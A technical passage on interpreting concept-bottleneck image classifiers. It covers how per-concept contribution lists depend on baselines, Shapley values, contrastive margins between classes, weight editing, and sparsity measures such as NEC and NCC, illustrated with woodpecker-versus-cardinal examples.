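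The count of active concepts probably makes the ordinary sparse models look more complicated than they are, because it includes a concept however little it affects the outcome. A class whose logit is 10 below the predicted class's has about 0.00005 times its probability, so a concept that slightly changes only that class's logit makes no practical difference. The predicted class's logit in the label-free model still comes from about 30 concepts. But the count does show that the chart for one class isn't a complete list of what affected its probability.

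Selection also changes what a weight means. A concept's weight is the slope of the logit only while the concept is among the top 42; outside them, small changes in its score don't affect the logit. Whether a concept is selected also depends on the other concepts, because a rise in one similarity can push another concept out of the top 42. You can't tell from the weights alone which concepts will contribute to a decision, so a global reading is less informative for this model than for a head without selection.

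### Finding faulty weights through single decisions

Local and global readings can also work together. Oikarinen and colleagues used explanations of individual mistakes to find weights in their ImageNet model that needed changing. They sorted the model's mistakes into four types:

- The label is wrong or ambiguous, so the model may not have made a real mistake.
- The model lacks a concept that it needs, such as a fine pattern that separates two species of snake.
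- A concept score is wrong, as with "a hat" in the picture of a strainer.
- The concept scores look right, but the weights still lead to the wrong class.

Only the last type calls for a change to the head. In one example, the model labelled a photograph of a hamper "shopping basket". Two of the five highest-scoring concepts were kinds of basket, and the others were rope, a fishing net and "made of rope or string", all of which seemed reasonable. After looking into how the two objects differ, the researchers decided that hampers are more often woven, so they raised the hamper class's weight for "made of rope or string" and lowered the shopping basket class's weight by the same amount. In another case, they used "a green color" to change a prediction from cricket to grasshopper.

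They looked for these concepts among the highest scores, not among the largest contributions. A weight that is wrongly close to zero produces a contribution close to zero, so the concept won't appear in a top-k list of contributions, however clearly the photograph shows it. A reader can use that list to spot a weight that is too large, but finding one that is too small requires looking at the scores and knowing which concepts the model should have used.

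The five edits mentioned earlier changed only 10 of the head's weights. They produced a net gain of 21 correct predictions on the 50,000 validation images, raising accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that it is fairer to measure the gain against the 500 validation images of the ten classes they edited, which would make it 4.2 percentage points. This assumes that all the changes fell on those 500 images. But the edits alter ten logits on every image, so the prediction for an image from any other class could also change to or from an edited class.

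The result shows that a person can trace a mistake to a weight and fix it without retraining. It is weaker evidence that such edits improve a model overall. The five edits were the beneficial ones from what the researchers describe as a quick exploration, and they judged the benefit on the same validation images they used to measure the final accuracy. The gain might well have been smaller on new images.

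Schrodi and colleagues later used GPT-4o to choose the edits. They showed it a misclassified image and the five largest contributions to both the wrong class and the right one, then asked for weight changes that would fix the mistake without affecting other images. The suggested changes were sometimes too large and made correct predictions wrong, so the researchers scaled them down. In the 2024 version they used the test images to choose the scaling, which gives only an upper bound on the benefit, but in 2025 they used the training images instead.

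The later paper shows three edits, which corrected a loggerhead sea turtle labelled "volcano", a tench labelled "eel" and a flamingo labelled "goose". Test accuracy was 79.322 per cent before each edit. It did not change after the turtle edit, but it rose to 79.328 per cent after the tench edit (a net gain of three images) and to 79.326 per cent after the flamingo edit (a net gain of two).

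## What is a contribution measured against?

In the worked example, "red head" contributes 2.00 to the woodpecker logit. That figure depends on two comparisons that a bar chart doesn't show. One is with a baseline, the score at which the concept would contribute nothing. The other is with the other classes, because a concept that raises every logit equally doesn't favour any of them. Changing either comparison can change how the concepts rank without changing any prediction.

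### Moving the zero point

Pick any number r(k) as the baseline for concept k and measure the contribution from there:

contribution(k, c) = w(c,k) × (s(k) − r(k))

Each contribution has now lost w × r, so the bias has to take up the same amount if the logit is to stay where it was:

new bias(c) = b(c) + w(c,1) × r(1) + … + w(c,K) × r(K)

The choice of baselines does not change any photograph's logits or probabilities. The new bias is the logit the class would get if every concept were at its baseline.

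Standardising puts every baseline at the training mean. To see how much this matters, suppose that the toy model's head took raw scores for two of its concepts. (The scales here are different from the earlier illustration, in which "red head" averaged 0.21.)

| | Red head | Tree trunk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training mean | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Raw score on this photograph | 0.60 | 0.65 |
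| Raw weight for woodpecker | 0.8 / 0.20 = 4.0 | 0.2 / 0.05 = 4.0 |
| Contribution, raw score | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Contribution, standardised score | 2.00 | 0.20 |

"Tree trunk" moves from joint last to first in the ranking. Almost all of its 2.60 comes from the training mean, because an average photograph scores 0.60 on this concept and 4.0 × 0.60 is 2.40. The bias drops from 0 to −2.80 to compensate, so the woodpecker logit is still 3.42.

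The 0.20 is more useful for explaining what sets this photograph apart. Raw zero is a sensible baseline only if a score of zero has a clear meaning. For a sparse autoencoder, zero means the unit is inactive, and for a detector's probability, it means a confident "no". A cosine similarity of zero between a phrase and an image has no such clear meaning.

A contribution's sign can depend on the baseline. In the earlier example of a feather detector, the logits averaged 4 and one photograph had a logit of 3. With a raw weight of 0.5, feathers contribute +1.5 measured from a logit of zero and −0.5 measured from the average. A chart using the zero baseline would show feathers as evidence for the class, while a chart using the average would show "NOT feathers" as evidence against it.

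The missing crest is a similar case. Suppose the crest detector is a perfect yes-or-no one and a fifth of the training photographs show a crest. Absence then has a standardised score of −0.5, as in the worked example, and the raw weight for woodpecker is −1.5. The missing crest could contribute any of these amounts:

| Baseline | Contribution to woodpecker |
|---|---:|
| A bird without a crest | 0.00 |
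| The average photograph | 0.30 |
| A bird with a crest | 1.50 |

Against a crested bird, the missing crest would be the second-largest entry on the list. Against a crestless one, it wouldn't appear at all.

### The Shapley value of a linear head

A well-known argument for using the mean comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount the total rises when they join. Since that amount can depend on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

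Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explainer SHAP on this idea, with a model's input features as the members and its output as the earnings. The method needs a rule for features that haven't joined yet. Suppose each missing concept score is replaced by a random draw from the training data, made without regard to the scores that are already present. For a linear head, the expected logit is then:

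bias + (sum of weight × score for the concepts present) + (sum of weight × mean for the concepts missing)

When concept k joins, w × mean becomes w × score, so the total rises by w × (score − mean). It rises by that amount whichever concepts joined earlier, so the average over all orders is the same:

Shapley value(k, c) = w(c,k) × (s(k) − mean(k))

Lundberg and Lee give this formula as a corollary and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it first. Standardised scores have a mean of 0, so for them the Shapley value is exactly weight times score. A contribution chart for a head with standardised scores therefore already contains the values that SHAP would estimate for that head, with no sampling. (Lundberg and Lee print the bias as the starting value, which is right only if the features average zero. In the example with raw scores, the bias is −2.80 but the average woodpecker logit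 is 0.)

The argument is weaker than it may look because Lundberg and Lee's proof assumes a rule for absent features. They prove that, given such a rule, only one way of dividing the output has three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature's share is zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds more. If absent concepts are set to a raw score of zero, the shares are 2.40 for the red head and 2.60 for the trunk. Both lists consist of Shapley values, so the theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use.

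Measuring from the mean can also give different credit to features that the model treats identically. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, consider a model that adds two features, each of which can be 1 or 2. Suppose the first feature is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and the second in only 10 per cent. When both are 2, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, which they regard as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, don't think this is a problem, since the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. Their view seems right if the question is what is unusual about an input, though measuring from the mean keeps near-universal concepts such as feathers low on the list.

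### Should the baseline respect correlations?

Drawing the missing scores independently of the others ignores correlations between concepts. For example, birds with long straight bills may often be on tree trunks. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional average, which takes the missing features from cases that match the features already present. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximate it with independent draws. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules agree if the features are independent.

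When features are correlated, the conditional rule can credit a concept that the head doesn't use. "Tree trunk" has a weight of 0 for cardinal. Suppose its scores are linearly related to those of "red head", with a correlation of 0.4, and neither concept is correlated with any other. If the trunk is added before the red head, its score of 1.0 raises the expected red-head score from 0 to 0.4, which adds 0.40 to the expected cardinal logit. If it is added afterwards, it adds nothing. The trunk's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.20, and the red head's falls from 2.50 to 2.30. A zero weight would no longer keep a concept off the list, so much of the benefit of a sparse head would be lost.

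Janzing and colleagues give a starker example, in which a model copies its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal. The conditional rule gives each input half of the credit. They object that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever relations hold between the things those inputs describe. Finding the effect of one input therefore means setting it to a value and leaving the rest alone, which corresponds to the draws that ignore correlations. On this view, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee adopted for convenience is the right definition.

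Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using correlated artificial data and smartphone motion recordings. Their preferred rule, which ignores correlations, came closer than the conditional rule to what they took as the correct attribution, weight × (score − mean). This adds little to the argument, because their preferred rule produces that formula for any linear model.

Other researchers want the conditional version. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the simple formula for independent features and then work out a linear model's values when features depend on one another. One reason to account for dependence is that independent draws can produce impossible inputs, such as a crest on a bird with no visible head. A nonlinear model might behave strangely on such an input, but a linear head can't, because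 its expected logit depends only on the means. The simple formula is the better choice for a list meant to show which concept scores the head used. The conditional values are suited to showing how much seeing one score would help to predict the logit.

### Choosing reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have long had to choose a baseline. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to disclose the main reasons, either in its notice or on request. Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up, much as a linear head does. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to pick the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, but one uses the average of all applicants and the other uses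 the average of those whose total was at or just above the pass mark.

These invented numbers show how the two can disagree. The pass mark is 80, and the applicant has 60 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 27 | 7 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 21 | 11 |
| Repayment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 36 | 6 |
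| **Total** | **60** | **107** | **47** | **84** | **24** |

The applicant's main problem is income when compared with everyone, but length of residence when compared with people who only just passed. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, as is any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

Some of the other rules would be sensible for concept lists too. The reasons have to be factors that the scorecard actually used, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain the direction of an effect, so "length of residence" is enough, and a refused applicant can guess that the residence was too short. But a concept chart needs to show the sign of each contribution, because readers often can't guess which way a concept counted.

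An applicant probably wants to know why the lender rejected them but approved others with similar totals. Applicants who barely passed are a better baseline for that question than applicants in general. Similarly, a classifier's user may want to know why it chose one class over another that looks like it.

### Why woodpecker rather than cardinal?

The margin between two classes is the difference between their logits. In the worked example it is 3.42 − 1.41 = 2.01, and it can be divided among the concepts in the same way as a logit:

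contribution to the margin = (w(woodpecker,k) − w(cardinal,k)) × s(k)

| Concept | To woodpecker | To cardinal | To the margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red head | 2.00 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| Black-and-white wings | 0.72 | −0.40 | 1.12 |
| NOT crest | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.75 |
| Long straight bill | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.44 |
| Tree trunk | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **3.42** | **1.41** | **2.01** |

The red head tops the woodpecker list, but it is the only concept that favours the cardinal over the woodpecker. If the bird's head were of average redness, the model's probability for woodpecker would rise from 88 to 92 per cent. The model predicts woodpecker because of the wings and the missing crest.

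Unlike a single logit, a margin also determines the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, which is e raised to the power of the margin. Here exp(2.01) is about 7.5, so the model gives woodpecker about 7.5 times the probability of cardinal. Each concept multiplies this ratio by its own factor, which is exp(1.12), or about 3.1, for the wings and exp(−0.50), or about 0.6, for the red head.

Comparing contributions between the two classes changes which concept matters most in the stingray mistake that Schrodi and colleagues documented. "Blue/green dots", which topped the stingray list, favoured stingray over electric ray by 1.18. "Dotted ray skin", only third on that list, favoured electric ray by 1.55. The concept that did most to separate the two classes therefore supported the correct answer, electric ray.

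### Different lists from identical predictions

The trouble with single-class lists goes deeper than an unhelpful ranking. Take any head and subtract the same amount d(k) from every class's weight for concept k. Every logit then falls by d(k) × s(k). Call this amount D. It varies between photographs but is the same for every class on any one photograph. As noted earlier, such a uniform change doesn't affect the softmax probabilities: it multiplies every exp(logit) by exp(−D), which cancels. The two heads therefore agree on every possible input. Here is what happens to "red head" when d is 0.9 or 1.0:

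| Amount subtracted | Weights (woodpecker, cardinal) | Contribution to woodpecker | Contribution to cardinal | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.1, 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1.0 | −0.2, 0.0 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Subtracting 0.9 moves the red head from first to third on the woodpecker list and changes the sign of its contribution. The woodpecker logit falls from 3.42 to 1.17, but the probabilities stay the same. As long as a concept's score isn't zero, we can give it any contribution to woodpecker by choosing d.

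The contribution to the margin does not change, because d cancels when one weight is subtracted from the other. Conversely, the probabilities determine every margin, and if the concept scores can vary independently, the margins determine every difference between two classes' weights. The probabilities determine nothing more about the weights, so the absolute level of a concept's weights has to be set some other way.

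Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, found this problem in generalised additive models. These models replace each weight with a curve, so a feature's effect needn't be linear, and doctors and other experts read the curves to understand the model. Zhang and colleagues drew the curves of six toy models, each with three classes and one feature. All three curves rose in one model, fell in another and oscillated in a third, yet all six models made identical predictions. The probability of one class rose steadily with the feature while the probabilities of the other two fell, and none of the six sets of curves showed this pattern.

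A class's logit can rise while its probability falls, if other logits rise faster. "Red head" does this in the worked example, where one more unit adds 0.8 to the woodpecker logit and 1.0 to the cardinal's. Models with two outcomes, such as the credit scorecard, usually avoid the problem because they have a single logit that represents the difference between the outcomes. For three or more classes, Zhang and colleagues wrote a procedure that adjusts the curves after training so that they rise and fall with the probabilities, without changing the predictions. It also works for multiclass logistic regression, which is the same kind of model as a linear head with softmax.

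### How regularisation picks one list

Training settles on one of these equivalent heads because the weight penalty differs between them. In the worked example, the absolute values of the two red-head weights sum to 1.8, and subtracting 0.9 from each weight reduces that sum to 0.2. If woodpecker and cardinal were the only classes, an elastic net solver at its optimum would return weights of −0.1 and 0.1, not 0.8 and 1.0.

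If we add three classes whose weight for "red head" is 0, such as gull, heron and crow, the sum of the absolute weights is still 1.8. Subtracting 0.9 from all five weights would give the new classes weights of −0.9 and raise the sum to 2.9, so the solver keeps 0.8 and 1.0. The red head's contribution to woodpecker is now 2.00 instead of −0.25, even if the new classes have a negligible probability on this photograph.

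In general, the L1 part of the penalty is smallest when the median of a concept's weights across the classes is zero, and the L2 part is smallest when their mean is zero. Sparse heads for large datasets come close to satisfying both. In the label-free ImageNet model, a concept has nonzero weights for fewer than eight of the 1,000 classes on average. If none of those weights exceeds 1 in size, the mean across all 1,000 classes is within about 0.008 of zero. A contribution in such a head is therefore roughly a comparison with a typical ImageNet class, for which the concept has zero weight. For example, a red head is a strong reason to prefer woodpecker to a typical class, since most ImageNet classes aren't birds.

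Fitting the same model in other ways would lead to other lists. In *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*, Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) use one set of weights per class to identify cell types from gene activity. They note that one class can instead be the reference, with the weights of every other class expressed as differences from it. If cardinal were the reference, its weights would all be 0 and its list of contributions would be empty, while the woodpecker list would be the same as the margin list above. Fuetterer and colleagues also describe a penalty by Nibbering and Hastie that applies to the differences between classes, weighted by how similar the classes are. Subtracting the same amount from every class's weights doesn't change those differences, so this penalty wouldn't determine which list to use.

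### The case for contrastive lists

A contrastive explanation gives the reason P happened rather than an alternative, Q. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) cites Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences for the view that people usually explain things this way, instead of listing every cause. Contrast is most useful when a model has confused two classes or scored one only slightly above the other.

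Researchers applied the idea to neural networks before applying it to lists of concepts. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes heatmaps that show which parts of an image favour the predicted class over a chosen rival. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) worked on text in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They observed that when the last layer is linear, a choice between two classes depends only on those two classes' rows of weights. They used this to remove the parts of the network's representation that don't affect the choice.

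Visser and colleagues divide the margin among concepts they extract automatically from a ResNet-50, ten per class. They use integrated gradients, which moves the concept scores from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the effect on the margin. When only a linear layer follows the concepts, each small step has the same effect, so a concept's contribution is the weight difference times its distance from the baseline, as in the formula above. Their baseline is zero for every concept, meaning that none is present.

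The main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds the network often confuses. One of the beagle concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but did little to separate the two breeds. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts that partly cancelled, much like the red head. When the rival was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

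Visser and colleagues also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts and measuring the change in the margin. Removing the concepts their ranking chose moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing those from a random ranking. Their ranking also did better than the ordinary single-class ranking, most clearly for concepts that favour the rival. The comparison with the single-class ranking is a little unfair, because that ranking came from a different method that gives unsigned scores, so it could not separate the concepts for one class from those for the other. They also warn against relying on the exact sizes of their scores, since the extracted concepts reconstruct the network's activations imperfectly. A linear head over named concepts doesn't have this reconstruction problem.

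### One list per rival

The drawback is that each rival class needs its own list of contributions, and an ImageNet prediction has 999 rivals. The same concept can also support the prediction in one list and count against it in another. Suppose the toy model also had a class for blue jays with a red-head weight of −0.4. The red head would then contribute (0.8 + 0.4) × 2.5 = 3.00 to the margin over the jay, but it would still contribute −0.50 to the margin over the cardinal. Using the second most probable class as the rival is reasonable, but a user who suspects some other class will need a different list.

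Contrastive lists can also be longer, since two classes with about 30 nonzero weights each can have up to 60 concepts contributing to the margin between them. They also still need a baseline. With the raw scores from the start of this section, the tree trunk would contribute 2.60 to the margin over the cardinal, far more than any other concept, and the biases would make up the difference.

One way to avoid choosing a rival is to explain the probability instead of the logit. The rate at which the logarithm of a class's probability changes with a concept score is:

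w(c,k) − (average of all classes' weights for k, weighted by their probabilities)

Each rival now counts in proportion to its probability, and subtracting a constant from every class's weight makes no difference. Multiplying this rate by the red head's score gives about −0.06 for woodpecker, which is the −0.50 from the margin times the cardinal's probability of 12 per cent. But the rate changes as the scores change, so these amounts no longer add up to anything exact. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplements a similar method for image heatmaps. The reviewers had to correct parts of it, but they agreed that starting from the softmax output gives a more relevant contrastive explanation, and extended the method to newer architectures.

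*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which also concerns image heatmaps, offers some contrary evidence. It found that explaining logits preserves information about where a class's evidence is, and that the gap between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. This is reassuring for ImageNet as a whole, but less so for a photograph where two similar bird species share nearly all the probability, because the other 998 classes then have almost no effect on the comparison.

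The best argument for the single-class list is that it accurately describes the trained model. Other heads with different weights would have made the same predictions, but this head's weight is 0.8, and it added 2.00 to the woodpecker logit. Anyone who wants to check the calculation or edit that weight needs those numbers. They are the wrong numbers only for explaining why the model preferred woodpecker to cardinal. Schrodi and colleagues printed the contributions to stingray and electric ray side by side, which takes one extra column and lets the reader subtract one from the other.

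## How much of a decision does a top-k list account for?

A top-k list leaves out every concept ranked below k, so a reader needs some measure of what is missing. The simplest is coverage, which is the sum of the absolute contributions on the list divided by the sum of all absolute contributions to that class. For the woodpecker photograph, the absolute contributions add up to 3.42:

| k | Concept added | Contribution | Coverage |
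|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Red head | 2.00 | 58% |
| 2 | Black-and-white wings | 0.72 | 80% |
| 3 | NOT crest | 0.30 | 88% |
| 4 | Long straight bill | 0.20 | 94% |
| 5 | Tree trunk | 0.20 | 100% |

Coverage rises quickly here because the model has only five concepts. In real models, coverage depends mostly on how sparse the head is. Srivastava and colleagues printed top-5 lists for the same bird photographs from several models, including two from 2023 with dense heads, LaBo and LM4CV. LaBo uses CLIP to score images against a large set of phrases from a language model, and LM4CV searches for a much smaller set of phrases.

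These charts don't contain enough information to calculate coverage exactly. The remainder is a net sum, in which positive and negative contributions may have cancelled. But the absolute contributions behind it must add up to at least its own size, which gives an upper limit:

coverage ≤ listed / (listed + |remainder|)

Here "listed" is the sum of the absolute contributions on the list. For a photograph of a yellow bird, the limits are:

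| Model | Sum of the five listed | Remainder | Coverage is at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-free model | 5.50 | 5.53 | 50% |
| LM4CV | 499.09 | −257.02 | 66% |
| LaBo | 0.10 | 42.29 | 0.2% |

For two other birds, the label-free model's limits are 58 and 63 per cent. So even with a sparse head of about 30 nonzero weights per class, a list of five may leave out a third to a half of the total. Oikarinen and colleagues found that removing the sparsity penalty made their model more accurate on most datasets (accuracy rose from 71.95 to 74.09 per cent on ImageNet, and from 43.68 to 48.25 on the scene dataset Places365), but it also produced the unreadable poodle chart described earlier.

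LaBo is the extreme case. Its list for a brightly coloured songbird has five phrases, such as "colors are very vibrant and beautiful", which contribute 0.02 each. The remainder is 41.25. An unlisted concept can contribute at most about 0.025, or it would be on the list, so at least 1,650 concepts must make up the remainder. Srivastava and colleagues state that LaBo's top five usually account for less than 0.01 per cent of a prediction. Their printed examples come to about 0.24 per cent, which is higher but not much more useful to a reader.

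Part of LaBo's remainder may come from the choice of baseline. The remainder is nearly the same for all three birds (41.25, 41.69 and 42.29), although they look quite different, which suggests that almost any bird photograph would produce much of it. Measuring contributions from the training mean would move this shared amount into the bias, and the list might then cover more of the rest.

### When contributions cancel

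People often describe a contribution as a share of the logit. This works for the woodpecker, whose five contributions are all positive and whose bias is zero, so that coverage and share of the logit are the same number. For the cardinal, they come apart:

| Concepts listed for cardinal | Signed sum | Share of the logit (1.41) | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red head | 2.50 | 177% | 70% |
| … and NOT crest | 2.05 | 145% | 82% |
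| … and black-and-white wings | 1.65 | 117% | 93% |
| … and long straight bill | 1.41 | 100% | 100% |

The red head's share of the logit is 177 per cent because it adds 2.50 and three negative contributions then subtract 1.09, so the share can't be read as a fraction of a whole. As the list gets longer, the list's share of the logit falls towards 100 per cent, while its coverage rises.

Contributions can cancel far more in large models with dense heads. For the songbird, LM4CV's four largest entries are 101.08, 94.03, 91.44 and 89.09, and the remaining concepts sum to −171.50. A reader who saw only the four entries would not know that the other concepts together count heavily against the predicted class. For the yellow bird, the five listed entries add up to 206 per cent of the net total.

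A list can also look complete because positive and negative contributions cancel. In the mistake that Schrodi and colleagues documented, the five largest contributions to "stingray" add up to 1.94 and the logit was 1.97, so a chart would show almost no remainder. (Under their 2024 definition, contributions don't add up exactly to the logit, as explained earlier, but the gap is small here.) The two concepts at the top of the list contribute 3.44, or 175 per cent of the logit, and the other three together reduce it by 1.50.

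Contributions can also cancel inside the remainder. If one unlisted concept contributes 0.5 and another contributes −0.5, the remainder is zero, even though either would have ranked third for the woodpecker. Splitting the remainder into two bars, one for positive contributions and one for negative, would solve this and let readers calculate the exact coverage.

### Counting concepts with NEC and NCC

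A builder can avoid a large remainder by training the head to a low NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class. The toy model has five nonzero weights for woodpecker and four for cardinal, so its NEC is 4.5. Srivastava and colleagues, who proposed the measure, suggest a target of 5, which they consider few enough for a person to inspect. They also intend this target to limit leakage, the class information that concept scores carry beyond what the concepts' names describe, and to allow models to be compared on equal terms.

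At NEC = 5, a top-5 list accounts for nearly all of a decision by construction. VLG-CBM's list for a bobolink adds up to 6.59, mostly from "black v on the back" (4.30) and a striped head (1.94). The remainder is 0.03, so the list probably covers more than 99 per cent of the decision. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM reached 73.15 per cent accuracy at NEC = 5, compared with 60.30 per cent for the label-free model.

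Lowering the NEC changes the model, though, and not just the length of its explanations. These are the label-free model's lists for the songbird before and after Srivastava and colleagues limited it to an NEC of 5:

| Concept | Original head | Head with NEC = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| NOT a brown and white color scheme | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| NOT white and black coloration | 1.66 | not listed |
| Iridescent feathers | 1.37 | 0.27 |
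| NOT a black bib with white stripes | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| NOT a black and white color scheme | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| NOT yellowish-brown wings | not listed | 0.25 |
| Remainder | 4.22 | 0.00 |

The second-largest reason has disappeared and the third has shrunk by four fifths. The new list accurately describes the new head, but it doesn't summarise the original head's decision. The new head is also much less accurate. On CUB, the label-free model's accuracy falls from 74.31 per cent in its original form to 53.51 per cent at NEC = 5.

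LM4CV shows that a list can fully account for a decision and still be of little use. Its head is dense, so it can have an NEC of 5 only if it has five concepts in total. The lists for all three birds then contain the same five phrases, including one about a pelican's tail. The remainder is always 0.00, but the model identifies only 3.63 per cent of the CUB birds correctly.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts a model's vocabulary more severely when there are fewer classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts to have nonzero weight. A two-class model with a single output could use at most five, which may be too few if a class is as varied as the pineapples described earlier.

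Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts, which counts contributions instead of weights:

n(i, c) = the smallest number of concepts whose absolute contributions to class c on image i add up to at least a share τ of the total

NCC = the average of n(i, c) over all images and all classes

For the woodpecker photograph with τ = 0.9, the woodpecker logit needs four concepts (94 per cent) and the cardinal logit needs three (93 per cent), so the average is 3.5. De Santis and colleagues use τ = 0.95. With τ = 1, every nonzero contribution counts, and they prove that NCC then equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

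Builders control NCC in the same way as NEC. De Santis and colleagues compared models at NCC = 5 and also averaged their accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30:

| Model | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average | CUB, NCC = 5 | CUB, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-free model | 62.20% | 69.08% | 58.08% | 71.09% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 72.18% | 73.64% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| Ordinary network | 76.15% | | 76.67% | |

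With short explanations, the label-free model's accuracy falls 7 points below its own average on ImageNet and 13 points below it on CUB. The newer model's accuracy falls by only 1.5 and 0.5 points. The newer model still trails the ordinary network by 4 points on ImageNet, so short explanations do reduce accuracy, but by much less than it seemed in 2023.

De Santis and colleagues also trained their own model to an NEC of 5, which allows a check of their argument. On the seven-class skin lesion dataset, the model had 29 concepts with nonzero weights and 69.38 per cent accuracy at NEC = 5, compared with 47 concepts and 72.75 per cent at NCC = 5. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy rose by less than a point, from 71.23 per cent at NEC = 5 to 72.18 per cent at NCC = 5. This pattern fits their argument. However, some of the gain probably arises because an NCC of 5 at 95 per cent coverage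 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5, since the head may keep extra weights that produce small contributions.

NCC has weaknesses as a guide to a single decision. It averages over all classes, so on ImageNet the predicted class makes up a thousandth of the average. A head could have an NCC of 5 while its predictions typically depended on 20 concepts. De Santis and colleagues mention the option of calculating NCC for the predicted class alone, which would suit top-k lists better, but their reported figures use all classes. NCC also ignores the signs of contributions, so a class with five large contributions that nearly cancel gets the same count as one with five that have the same sign.

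Neither measure takes the rival classes into account. De Santis and colleagues show the label-free model's explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike, in which four concepts contribute 4.00 in total and the other 204 add up to 0.0. The list accounts for the whole logit, but it does little to explain why the shrike narrowly beat the other classes when the model gave it a probability of only 8 per cent.

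### Does the list reproduce the decision?

A more direct test is to run the head with only the listed concepts. In a keep test, the concepts on the list keep their scores and all the others go to their training means, which are zero for standardised scores. If the prediction stays the same, the list was enough to produce it in that sense. Here is the woodpecker list, one entry at a time:

| Concepts kept | Woodpecker logit | Cardinal logit | Prediction |
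|---|---:|---:|---|
| Red head | 2.00 | 2.50 | Cardinal |
| … and black-and-white wings | 2.72 | 2.10 | Woodpecker |
| … and NOT crest | 3.02 | 1.65 | Woodpecker |
| … and long straight bill | 3.22 | 1.41 | Woodpecker |
| … and tree trunk | 3.42 | 1.41 | Woodpecker |

The top concept accounts for 58 per cent of the woodpecker logit, but using that concept alone gives the wrong class. Adding the wings concept makes the prediction woodpecker again, with a probability of 65 per cent instead of the original 88 per cent.

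A remove test instead sets the listed concepts to their means and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the red head widens woodpecker's margin over cardinal from 2.01 to 2.51, because the red head adds more to the cardinal logit than to the woodpecker logit. Removing the concepts on the woodpecker list in order never changes the prediction. The first four make up 94 per cent of the logit, but after they are removed, the tree trunk alone still gives woodpecker a lead of 0.20.

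Removing concepts in order of their contribution to the margin works much better. Removing the wings lowers the margin to 0.89, and removing "missing crest" as well lowers it to 0.14. Removing either the bill or the tree trunk next changes the answer, with the margin falling to −0.30 for the bill and −0.06 for the tree trunk. No single concept or pair is enough, so the smallest change that flips the decision involves three concepts and doesn't include the red head.

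The keep test measures whether the listed concepts are enough for the decision when everything else is average, and the remove test measures whether the model would make the same decision without them, so their results can differ. The tree trunk passes the keep test on its own (0.20 against 0.00) because the two average logits are tied and any small contribution towards woodpecker breaks the tie, but removing it has little effect. A concept can also top the list and fail both tests, as the red head does.

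The stingray mistake is a real example with a smaller margin, where stingray scores 1.97 and electric ray 1.65. Based on the printed contributions, setting "blue/green dots" to zero would lower the margin by 1.18 and correct the mistake. This is slightly uncertain because the gate subtracts a learned threshold from the similarity of 5.87 before passing it to the head, but the correction would still work if the threshold is below about 4.3. Removing "dotted ray skin", which is third on the stingray list, would increase the wrong class's margin.

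Deletion and insertion tests extend the same idea to a whole ranking. A deletion test removes concepts one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with every concept at its baseline and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall steeply during deletion and rise steeply during insertion.

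For a linear head, these tests are informative only if they record something other than the predicted class's logit, such as the margin, the predicted class or the accuracy. Removing a concept lowers that logit by exactly the concept's contribution, so removing the largest positive contributions first always gives the steepest possible fall.

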